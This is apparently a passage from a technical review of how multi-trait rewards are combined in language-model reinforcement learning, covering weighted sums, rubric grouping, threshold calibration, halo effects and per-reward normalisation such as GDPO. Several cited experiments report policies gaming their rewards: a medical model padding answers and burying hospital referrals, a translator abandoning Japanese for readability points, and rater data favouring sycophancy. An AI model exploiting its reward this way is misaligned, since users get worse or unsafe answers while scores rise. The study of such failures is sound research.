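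Training usually has no pass mark. Group-relative training compares the total scores of several answers, so an answer that fails a trait can outrank one that satisfies it. A yes-or-no criterion rules this out only if its weight is greater than all the other weights combined. Only one criterion or group can have that much weight, and in this rubric it is the wrong one, the group on possible causes. An answer that covers the possible causes and nothing else earns 118 points, while one that does everything else, including sending the user to hospital, earns 115. The causes have so much weight because each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

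### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

The main experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests what a policy learns from a weighted sum of medical criteria. The researchers trained two Qwen3 language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, to reply to single medical messages. Each prompt came with a rubric, typically of about 30 criteria. A language model acting as judge marked each criterion as met or missed, and the reward was the weighted share of points earned. Training ran for 300 steps of group-relative training, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty, and was repeated with three random seeds.

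They then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, using a different judge. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, similar to those in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by practising doctors and kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The table shows averages for the smaller model.

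| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 |
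| Weighted sum with a KL penalty (β = 0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 |

The weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but cut appropriateness by more than half, from 62.5 to 29.5 in the larger model. In a repeat training run of the smaller model, more than half of the drop came in the first 50 steps. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long answer.

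The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, which is good evidence that adding up separate scores caused part of the damage. A strict all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem essential, because a version with partial credit for each rewritten group reached 36.3, and a single overall score from the judge did about as well. In all of these versions, the judge no longer gives each criterion its own score to be added into the reward.

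None of these versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1, partly because the untrained model gave cautious answers that left out much of what the detailed criteria required. The grouped rewards also still added the groups together, so extra material kept raising the reward, and answers remained more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

The other changes to the weighted sum helped little or prevented learning. Making answers 42% shorter barely made them more appropriate. The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but it kept the model close to where it started and removed most of the gain in coverage. Tripling the critical weights failed, as the veto condition would predict. In a list of 30 equally weighted criteria, tripling the weight of a critical one would raise its share of the total from about 3% to about 9%, but it would need more than half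 to outrank all the others combined.

The direction of the result seems more certain than its size. The judge that measured a 28.1-point drop agreed with doctors almost as well as doctors agreed with one another, but a judge from the same family as the training judge measured a drop of only 8.2 points. Two judges that compared pairs of answers without a rubric chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs where their choices were consistent.

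The effect also varied by subject. On a separate test of whether answers were focused and suited the user, training on a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the improvement, though they suggest the model may have worked extra material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

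### Where a weighted sum works well

Weighted sums remain the default for rubric rewards, according to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. One attraction is that they are transparent, as long as developers keep the separate scores. But the weights can misrepresent how much each criterion counts. If a judge separates good answers from bad ones by 20 points on one criterion and by 10 on another, the first has twice the influence at equal weight. Equalising these gaps can make rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues did so using the true labels, the share of answer groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction amplified noise.

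A weighted sum also rewards every improvement, which makes learning easier. Suppose instead that an answer earns points only if it meets all five criteria in a group, and that the policy meets each criterion half the time, independently of the others. Only one answer in 32 earns the points. With eight answers per prompt, there is a 78% chance that none of them does, and the policy then learns nothing from those criteria. A sum would distinguish an answer that meets four criteria from one that meets two. When the medical researchers merged each rubric into one all-or-nothing requirement, the answers in about two-thirds of the sampled groups all received identical rewards.

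More elaborate rules don't always rank answers better than a simple weighted sum. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and judgments fixed and changed only how the scores were combined. A simple weighted sum picked the better of two answers 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another, while more complex weightings and hierarchies scored between 71.3% and 73.3%. But the test used existing answers, and a rule that ranks those well can still fail when a policy is optimized for high totals over hundreds of training steps.

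*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) trained models and found no clear difference between seven ways of combining 12 trait scores, including a weighted sum, the lowest score and a product. The comparison used GPT-2-medium, which is very small by current standards, and relied on a judge's overall preference between answers, so it is weak evidence about rare but serious failures on one trait.

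A weighted sum works well when a developer would trade one trait for another at a steady rate and no low level of either would make the answer unacceptable. Detail and brevity often fit, as do vividness and simplicity in a story, or low average power use and short average waiting times for a company that processes thousands of videos a day. Breadth can fit too. On ResearchQA, a test of research questions that rewards thorough coverage, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups scored 61.1.

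The exchange rate between traits only has to be steady over the scores that training produces. Suppose the true value of safety is the square root of its score. A weight that is right at a score of 0.64 is only about 12% too high at 0.81, but at 0.04 it is a quarter of what it should be. A weighted sum could therefore work well for a model whose safety score stays between 0.6 and 0.8, but badly for one whose score sometimes drops close to zero.

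Safety, privacy and the decision to send someone to hospital usually need more protection than a weight can give. Accuracy needs that protection for some mistakes but not others. A developer might accept a slightly wrong date in exchange for a clearer explanation, but no amount of clarity makes up for a tenfold error in a dose.

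## How are reward models that score several traits built?

Setting a minimum for safety requires a separate safety score that means the same thing for every prompt, so that an answer scoring 0.5 is as safe for a question about painkillers as for one about pasta. Most multi-trait reward models provide separate scores, but in many of them the same score can mean different things for different prompts.

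### One model for each trait

The simplest design trains one reward model per trait, each on its own set of comparisons. For the safety model, for example, raters pick the safer of two answers to the same prompt. These models normally use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2))

Here x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the answers, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z). An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

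Each trait needs its own judgments, so comparing 10,000 pairs of answers on 12 traits would take 120,000 judgments. Williams used GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people to make them. Running 12 full reward models would also take a lot of memory. In Williams's tests, adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters attached to one shared model, worked just as well and needed no more memory than a single reward model.

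The separate models together predicted people's preferences better than one reward model trained on overall choices. A set based on GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single Llama-2-7b reward model with about 20 times as many parameters. Crowdworkers who chatted with two versions of Llama-2-7b preferred the one trained with separate reward models by a large margin. But the advantage shrank with larger models, so it may be slight for today's much larger ones.

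Keeping the models separate now seems more useful for controlling what gets rewarded than for improving accuracy. In Williams's data, for example, people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. With a separate sycophancy score, a developer can stop rewarding flattery without collecting new data.

Separate models may also help when the people giving feedback want different things. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on feedback from teachers, mostly computer scripts, with conflicting goals such as speed and low energy use. Each teacher had its own reward model, which kept learning from new comparisons while the robots trained. After every update, the system recalculated the rewards for all its stored experience. The robots learned adequate behaviour from as few as 260 comparisons per teacher, but made no progress with a single reward model trained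 on all the teachers' comparisons.

Three facts weaken this evidence for separate reward models. An agent trained on the average of separately learned rewards made no progress either. LEMUR trains six policies with different weights and is scored on the best one for each teacher, whereas a chatbot usually has to serve everyone with one policy. In three of the four environments, a rival method that pooled the comparisons but also trained six policies scored within one standard deviation of LEMUR on a standard measure of the trade-offs achieved.

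### One network with several outputs

A design that needs less compute gives one network several outputs. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They rated each answer on its own, so the work grew in proportion to the number of answers. The number of possible comparisons grows much faster, since ten answers to one prompt need ten sets of ratings but form 45 pairs.

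Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used at least three raters per answer and discarded about half of the annotations, which left 21,362 rated answers. The reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. Each trait's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with its own set of weights. Training minimises the squared difference between these scores and the raters' scores. One pass through the network produces all five scores, so scoring extra traits takes almost no additional computation.

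*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting the outputs themselves can take little compute. The researchers took an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, left it unchanged, and used ordinary linear regression on a CPU to fit 19 outputs to ratings from eight datasets. The resulting model, ArmoRM, uses a small additional network to weight the scores according to the prompt. The drawback is that the unchanged main network may not represent every trait. For example, if none of the numbers it produces reflect whether a dose is correct, a weighted sum of those numbers can't score that trait.

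### Scoring parts of an answer

One score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence was wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained three reward models. One scores parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scores sentences for factual errors, and the third scores the whole answer for missing information. The policy receives each reward, multiplied by its weight, at the end of the passage that was scored.

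To collect the data, workers marked the errors in one answer per question, which took about six minutes and cost $1.65. Comparing four answers to the same question in pairs took about as long and cost the same. The workers agreed more about each type of error than about which answer was better.

In a separate experiment on toxic language, training with one reward at the end of each answer reduced a toxicity score from 0.192 to 0.130, while training with a reward after each sentence reduced it to 0.081. Each sentence's reward was the amount by which that sentence lowered the toxicity score, so an answer's rewards added up to the single reward, apart from a constant. The greater reduction therefore seems to have come from rewarding each sentence, not from defining toxicity differently.

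Sentence scores are also useful for minimums. Applying the minimum to the lowest-scoring sentence can catch a dangerous sentence that averaging with 20 harmless ones could hide.

### Written rules and rubrics

Many recent designs rely on judge models and written criteria. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) was an early example. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), it showed that developers can combine rules written in ordinary language and use them directly as rewards for safety. Developers can revise a rule by editing a sentence, but they usually need new ratings to change what a trained reward model rewards.

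Rubrics as Rewards, a 2025 method from Gunjal and colleagues, uses a different rubric for each prompt. For the toothache question, the criteria might include giving the correct maximum dose and suggesting a visit to a dentist. The explicit version checks each criterion in a separate judge call and combines the results in a weighted sum. In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall score. With 30 criteria and eight answers per prompt, the explicit version needs 240 calls, compared with eight for the implicit version. But the implicit version produces no separate safety score, so a developer can't apply a safety minimum.

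Some newer methods also train a model to write the rubrics. One of them, EvoLM, favours criteria that separate better answers from worse ones. Shan and Shao point out that this may neglect important criteria that rarely separate answers. For example, if 99% of answers contain nothing dangerous, a safety criterion almost never changes the ranking, even though it is the most important one to keep. Another method, OpenRS, writes new criteria for each pair of answers, which makes scores from different pairs hard to compare. OpenRS also adds checks on individual answers as guardrails.

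Judges' scores are fairly imprecise. Shan and Shao cite rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 with human judgments, which would mean that judges and humans order about 65% to 70% of pairs the same way. The best level of detail in a rubric depends on the judge. In EvoLM, using a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters forced the rubric writer to produce more precise criteria, and the resulting policies were better than those trained with judges of up to 32 billion parameters.

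If developers update the judge during training, the same answer can start to score differently on the same criterion. Shan and Shao propose detecting this by repeatedly scoring a fixed set of answers and correlating the new scores with the original ones. But if the judge becomes more lenient and every score rises by 0.1, the correlation stays perfect, even though an answer that used to score 0.45 now passes a minimum of 0.5. Developers who use thresholds should therefore also track how many of the fixed answers pass.

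### Why comparisons cannot support a threshold

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Suppose we add a number c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x, choosing a different number for each prompt. The predicted probability becomes

σ([r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)]) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)).

The c(x) cancels, so the old and new scores fit the raters' choices equally well. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which set of scores is right. In the table's invented example, c(x) is −1.4 for the toothache question and +1.0 for a request for a pasta recipe.

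| Answer | Safety score | Safety score after adding c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Toothache, ordinary dose | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Toothache, dangerous dose | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Pasta, detailed recipe | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Pasta, short recipe | −0.2 | 0.8 |

With the original scores, a minimum of 0.5 accepts the dangerous dose and rejects both recipes. With the new scores, it rejects only the dangerous dose. Both sets of scores give the ordinary dose the same 80% chance of beating the dangerous one. Training a real network will produce a particular c(x), but the comparisons do not favor one that makes 0.5 the boundary of acceptable safety. *HelpSteer2* similarly notes that an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

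A weighted sum avoids this problem in group-relative training. Adding c(x) to a trait's scores raises every answer's total and the group's mean by the same amount, so subtracting the mean removes it. A threshold applies before the subtraction, so c(x) can change which answers pass. A developer could train successfully on a weighted sum of comparison-based scores, then add a minimum that rejects answers almost arbitrarily.

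Standard tests may not reveal the problem in advance. RewardBench, a common benchmark for reward models, checks whether a model gives a higher score to the better of two answers to the same prompt. A model can do this every time even if its scores can't be compared across prompts.

Thresholds also do not carry over from one reward model to another. *reward-lens* (2026) measured the score gaps between better and worse answers in two reward models. The gaps were 4 to 10 points in Skywork and 0.02 to 0.10 in ArmoRM.

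### Giving scores a fixed meaning

Training on absolute ratings removes the arbitrary constant c(x), because adding it to a predicted rating makes the prediction worse. For every prompt, a minimum of 3 then means whatever the rating guidelines define as a 3.

This works only if raters apply the guidelines consistently. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement on helpfulness started at 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Clearer guidelines, quality checks and the removal of disputed answers raised it to 0.79, but agreement on coherence reached only 0.43. Training on squared error also teaches a model to predict the average rating. If the model can't distinguish an answer that deserves a 0 for safety from one that deserves a 4, it predicts about 2, which hides the risk that the minimum is meant to catch.

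Developers can still use comparisons alongside ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to the same dataset and proposed a way to train on both. The resulting reward model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models at the time. However, any training stage that uses only comparisons lets the constant change again.

Yes-or-no criteria also give a threshold a fixed meaning. The judge decides whether a single answer meets a criterion, such as whether it recommends more than the maximum dose on the label. There is no second score to subtract, so no constant can cancel. The criterion doesn't record how far an answer exceeds the limit, so a dose slightly over it and one ten times over both count as failures. The result also depends on how strict the judge is, so a developer should compare the judge's decisions with those of qualified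 people. This is easier for a concrete criterion about doses than for a vague one such as "the answer is safe".

Another remedy is to subtract the score of a reference answer to the same prompt:

r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)

Any c(x) cancels here too, but this time that is useful. If the ordinary dose is the reference, the dangerous dose scores −1.4 in both columns of the table. A minimum of zero then means "at least as safe as the reference". This requires a reference for every prompt, which the starting model can easily supply. The minimum then prevents the model from becoming less safe during training, much like the breeders' restricted index. But a less safe reference makes the minimum less strict, so if the starting model gave a dangerous answer, an equally dangerous one passes.

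Raters could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons produced better reward models than comparisons within one prompt. They should also help with thresholds, because c(x) no longer cancels when the prompts differ. If the comparisons connect all the prompts, only one constant remains for the whole dataset, and people could set it by deciding which of a few answers are acceptable. However, raters would have to answer odd questions, such as whether a pasta recipe is more helpful than advice about a toothache.

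### When one impression affects every score

Scores with a fixed meaning can still fail to measure separate traits because of the halo effect, the tendency for an overall impression to influence ratings of individual traits. For example, a rater who likes a clear and confident answer may also rate it as safer than it is.

In *HelpSteer2*, ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original *HelpSteer*. The researchers suggest that nearly all the newer answers were coherent, so helpfulness depended more on factual accuracy. This is plausible, and a high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, since correct answers do tend to be more helpful.

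Random errors in ratings limit how strongly two traits can correlate. If each published rating is an average over three raters, and individual raters agree at 0.79, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness could be at most about 0.92, even if they were the same trait. That limit assumes that errors on one trait are unrelated to errors on the other. The actual correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that some errors affected both ratings. But the margin is small, and a halo effect isn't the only possible cause, since a rater who overlooks a factual mistake will rate both traits too highly.

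Automated scores can have the same problem. Williams asked GPT-3.5-Turbo about one trait at a time and told it to ignore other qualities, but its choices on some traits were still fairly strongly correlated. Most of ArmoRM's scores correlated highly with verbosity. Its designers corrected for this by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others, choosing the multiple that made the correlation zero on a reference dataset. This moves the scores off their original scale. If the multiple were 0.5, an answer that scored 3 for safety and 4 for verbosity would have a corrected safety score of 1, so a developer would have to set any minimum again after the correction.

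One test for a halo checks whether two traits correlate more strongly when one person rates both than when a different person rates each. Suppose that accuracy and safety ratings correlate at 0.8 when they come from one person, but at only 0.5 when they come from two. If both correlations use the same answers and the raters are equally reliable, the extra correlation comes from having one person rate both traits. The same test works with two judge models.

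Another test changes one trait and leaves the others unchanged. A researcher could take a dangerous answer about painkillers, improve only the writing, and see whether its safety score rises. The test also works on a finished reward model, where one trait can affect another's score because the outputs share a network, even if the original ratings had no halo effect.

A halo undermines a minimum because high scores on other traits can raise the score that the minimum checks. In the toothache example, answer A has a true safety of 0.1, accuracy of 0.9 and helpfulness of 1.0. Suppose its safety score is half its true safety and half the average of the other two traits. The score is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.95, or about 0.53, which passes a minimum of 0.5. The minimum is applied correctly, but the dangerous answer passes because its accuracy and helpfulness raised its safety score. A strong halo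 can also make several minimums act like one. If the scores for accuracy and safety are nearly identical, an answer that passes the accuracy minimum will usually pass an equal safety minimum, whatever its actual safety.

Annotation rules that keep traits separate can also cause a trait's score to miss errors. Wu and colleagues did not let workers mark the same passage as both irrelevant and factually wrong, and workers only had to check the facts in passages they had not already marked as irrelevant. A false and irrelevant remark about doubling the dose would therefore lower the relevance score but not the accuracy score, so an accuracy minimum could miss it. It is probably safer to have a separate rater or judge call check the whole answer for each trait that has a minimum. Traits that only enter the weighted sum can share a rater to save money.

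## How should the weights be set?

A trait's influence on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores vary among the answers being compared. Giving accuracy a weight of 0.4 and safety a weight of 0.2 therefore may not make accuracy matter twice as much. If every answer to a prompt scores 0.8 for safety, safety can't affect which of them training reinforces, however large its weight.

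### Weight times spread

As a rough rule, a trait's pull on training is its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores within the group. For the three toothache answers, this comes to 0.050 for accuracy, 0.068 for helpfulness and 0.077 for safety. Safety has the strongest pull, despite having half the weight of the other traits. The dangerous answer still gets the highest reward because it scores higher on both accuracy and helpfulness, and their pulls add up.

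*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact version of this rule for large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the correlation between one reward and the final training signal is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

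They also trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores tended to vary more. Under ordinary group-relative training, the readability of Llama-3.2-3B's translations rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while their accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model stopped writing Japanese and paraphrased the English in simple words, which earned 0.99 for readability. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers gave both rewards the same spread, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

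If the scores have a fixed meaning and the weights are the exchange rates the developer wants, a trait on which the answers differ greatly should have more influence. The choice between two answers that differ by 0.6 in safety and 0.02 in style should depend mostly on safety. Unequal spreads are a problem when a score's scale is an accident of how someone built the reward model. Adding Skywork's and ArmoRM's scores with equal weights, for example, would give Skywork at least 40 times the influence, because its score gaps are that much larger.

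### Normalising each reward separately

Group-relative training can also hide how many criteria an answer has met. Suppose two answers face two yes-or-no criteria worth one point each, and one answer fails both. If the other answer meets one criterion, the totals are 0 and 1. If it meets both, they are 0 and 2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −0.71 and +0.71, so meeting both criteria earns no more than meeting one. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of answers, which gives slightly smaller results than the version used for the toothache example.)

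Liu, Dong and colleagues proposed a remedy in *GDPO* (January 2026). For each reward separately, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. It multiplies the results by the weights and adds them up, then rescales the sums over the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. Before this rescaling, meeting one criterion earns 0.71 and meeting both earns 1.41. In September 2025, Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same method without the batch rescaling.

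Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO can distinguish between answers with equal totals, but their example doesn't work with equal weights. Two answers meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second, so every total is 1 and the standard method gives all three answers zero. The scores on the two criteria (1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1) become exact opposites after normalisation, so they cancel and GDPO gives zero too. GDPO can separate tied answers in other cases, such as when the weights differ.

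*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* objects that GDPO still weights traits implicitly. Within a single group this is exactly right, since dividing a trait's scores by their standard deviation has the same effect on the ranking as dividing the trait's weight by that number. The new weights can be worse than the old ones. In the toothache example, the sensible answer B won once safety had a weight of 0.3 and the other traits 0.35 each. With GDPO, the same weights put the dangerous answer A first again. Safety has the largest standard deviation of the three traits, so GDPO reduces its weight the most. One point of accuracy now offsets 3.6 points of safety, up from 1.2.

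### Does separate normalisation work in practice?

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with the standard method, which adds the rewards before normalising, on three tasks. The first was tool calling, in which a model must call external programs correctly and in a set format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy, against 30.2% with the standard method, and 80.7% of its answers had the right format, against 76.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct format.

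In the mathematics task, an answer earned one reward for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The table shows accuracy on AIME, a set of competition problems, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | Standard method | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
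| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO and the standard method both made answers shorter but lowered accuracy on AIME, and GDPO lowered it less. Across three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than the standard method in 10 of the 15 comparisons and less accurate in four. It produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. In the coding task with three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong answers.

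Reducing the weight on length had little effect until the cut was large. When Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and cut the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers on AIME moved by 1.3 points or less under either method. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They attribute this to a difference in difficulty, since the model learned to write short answers within about 100 steps, long before it got better at the mathematics. If a policy can satisfy a trait without doing much worse on the others, almost any positive weight on that trait will eventually be enough.

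Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME with the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%. However, the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The standard method reached only 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its answers were too long. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers, as expected.

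Later tests by other groups mostly favour separate normalisation, though the gains tend to be small. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) reports gains of 0.4 to 2.1 points on three image-classification datasets. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2% in answering questions about images. *LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model for both accuracy and speed, and found that removing separate normalisation made training noisier and lowered the peak reward.

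Normalising each reward separately seems most useful when the rewards have very different scales. *Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for agreement between sampled answers with one for the model's confidence. When the rewards were added before normalising, the confidence reward affected the update about ten times as strongly as the agreement reward, and accuracy fell. Normalising them separately corrected the imbalance, but the model still deteriorated after about 240 steps without another restraint.

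In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) tried four versions of a similar method on a search agent with five rewards, and none did as well as a single combined reward. Verma blames correlations between the rewards, but the evidence is weak because one version crashed and another ran out of memory.

### Rare failures and judge errors

Dividing by the spread has a large effect when nearly all answers get the same score. Suppose a yes-or-no safety check is applied to 16 answers. The table shows each answer's safety score after normalisation.

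| Number that fail | Each failing answer | Each passing answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.75 | +0.25 | 4.00 |
| 4 | −1.68 | +0.56 | 2.24 |
| 8 | −0.97 | +0.97 | 1.94 |
| 15 | −0.25 | +3.75 | 4.00 |

If only one of n answers fails, its normalised score is −(n − 1)/√n. According to *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), this is as extreme as a normalised score can get. This helps when the answer really is dangerous, because training then pushes strongly against a rare but serious failure. It may also explain why GDPO reduced overlong answers so consistently.

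However, the same effect can distort the trade-off between traits. Suppose that 8 of 16 answers to a maths problem are correct, and that one of the correct answers is slightly too long. With equal weights, GDPO gives the long correct answer −2.78 and each short wrong answer −0.72, so training would discourage the long correct answer more than the wrong ones. A plain sum would give them equal totals.

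Separate normalisation also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose all 16 answers to a prompt are safe, but the judge wrongly fails 2% of safe answers. In 72% of such groups, every answer passes and safety has no effect on training. In the other 28%, safety affects training only because the judge wrongly failed at least one answer. Usually it fails just one, which then scores −3.75. A developer who uses separate normalisation should therefore check a sample of the lone failures by hand, or have a second judge confirm them.

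If failures are common, the penalty may be too weak. When half the answers are unsafe, each unsafe answer loses only 0.97 on safety, which good scores on two other traits can offset. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) criticises GDPO because an answer that violates safety can still get a positive total. Normalising each trait separately changes how much of one trait is needed to offset a loss on another, but it still allows the offset.

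GDPO is not the only method that can magnify small differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by the spread makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little. In Wang's experiments with a text-based household game, agents earned 10 points for completing a task and a tiny reward for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward could supply most of the remaining variation, and dividing by the spread made it as influential as a large reward. Whether Wang set the prediction reward's coefficient to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents learned to predict well but ended up completing 1% of tasks or fewer. Removing only the division brought performance back to that of agents trained without the prediction reward.

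GDPO should avoid part of this problem if the developer multiplies by the weight after dividing by the spread. A weight applied to the raw reward has no effect, because the division cancels it.

Removing the division altogether does not work reliably. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) reports that removing it stopped training from collapsing on a programming task, where small differences in reward had produced large, unstable updates. But when Liu and colleagues removed it from the standard method in their tool-calling task, the model got the required format right 0% of the time.

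### Fitting weights to people's preferences

So far, the developer has chosen the weights and the question was whether training respects them. Another approach is to estimate the weights from people's overall choices between answers. If d1 is the difference between two answers' scores on the first trait, and so on, the model is

P(y1 beats y2) = σ(w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ... + wn·dn),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula and the fitting works the same way. Like the Smith–Hazel weights in breeding, the fitted weights are regression coefficients, so they automatically adjust for the scale of each score.

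Fitted weights can support the claim that an index predicts what raters prefer, but not that those preferences are good. The choices in Williams's data tended to favour sycophancy, so a fit to them could well give flattery a positive weight. Rare problems also have little influence on the fit. If only one pair in a hundred differs much in safety, a badly wrong safety weight hardly affects how well the index predicts the choices.

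Correlated traits make the separate weights unreliable. In an ordinary regression on two traits as closely related as helpfulness and correctness in *HelpSteer2*, the standard error of each weight is about 2.9 times what it would be if the traits were uncorrelated. An index that gives most of the weight to helpfulness and one that gives most of it to correctness would predict the raters' choices almost equally well. But the two indexes could have very different effects in training, because a policy trained on the first may learn to produce answers that seem helpful but are wrong.

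### Letting weights depend on the prompt

A single set of weights can't suit every prompt, since safety matters more for a question about painkillers than for one about pasta. ArmoRM therefore uses a small extra network, called a gating network, to set the weights for each prompt. The painkiller question might get a safety weight of 0.3 and the pasta question 0.05. The gating network is trained on people's overall preferences while the trait scores stay fixed. Its weights can't be negative and always add up to one.

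Because the network reads only the prompt, a policy can't reduce the weight on safety by phrasing its answer differently. This protection is weaker in a long conversation, where the prompt includes the policy's own earlier answers. The network can also misread a prompt. If someone asks about a dangerous dose in the middle of a recipe, the network might set the safety weight close to zero when safety matters most.

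Prompt-dependent weights are easy to justify when people want different trade-offs in different situations. But a gating network learns its weights from preferences, so it has the same limits as any other model fitted to preferences, and nobody has approved the weights it uses for a particular prompt. Developers could at least set a minimum weight for safety and review the prompts where the weight falls to that minimum. GDPO's effective weights also differ between prompts, but they depend on how much the sampled answers vary, not on what the prompt is about.

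### Changing weights during training

GDPO's effective weights also shift during training, because the spread of each trait changes. Other methods change the weights on a schedule. Chen and colleagues trained a model to turn an image into a short list of facts and then answer a question from that list alone. At the start, all the weight was on answering from the image and using the right format. The weight then moved gradually to the rewards for a short list that still contained enough information, so that the model could learn the basic task before having to be concise. The reported 2% gain is for GDPO over the standard method, so it doesn't measure how much the schedule helped.

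A schedule can also fail because normalisation cancels it. Wang tried gradually reducing the coefficient on the prediction reward, but the agents still collapsed. The coefficient had already fallen from 0.1 to about 0.07 when performance began to fall. The only schedule that worked removed the reward completely while the agents were still improving.

Some methods adjust weights according to the policy's progress. For example, a Lagrange multiplier raises the weight on a trait while its average is below a minimum. This is easy to justify because the developer has set that minimum. Raising the weight on whichever trait is improving most slowly is harder to justify. A trait may improve slowly because its scores are mostly noise, or because further gains aren't worth the losses in other traits.

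The best reason to change the weights on a schedule is to help the policy learn. A schedule still requires choosing the final weights, because training on them for long enough can undo what the policy learned under the earlier ones.

### Weights as a statement of values

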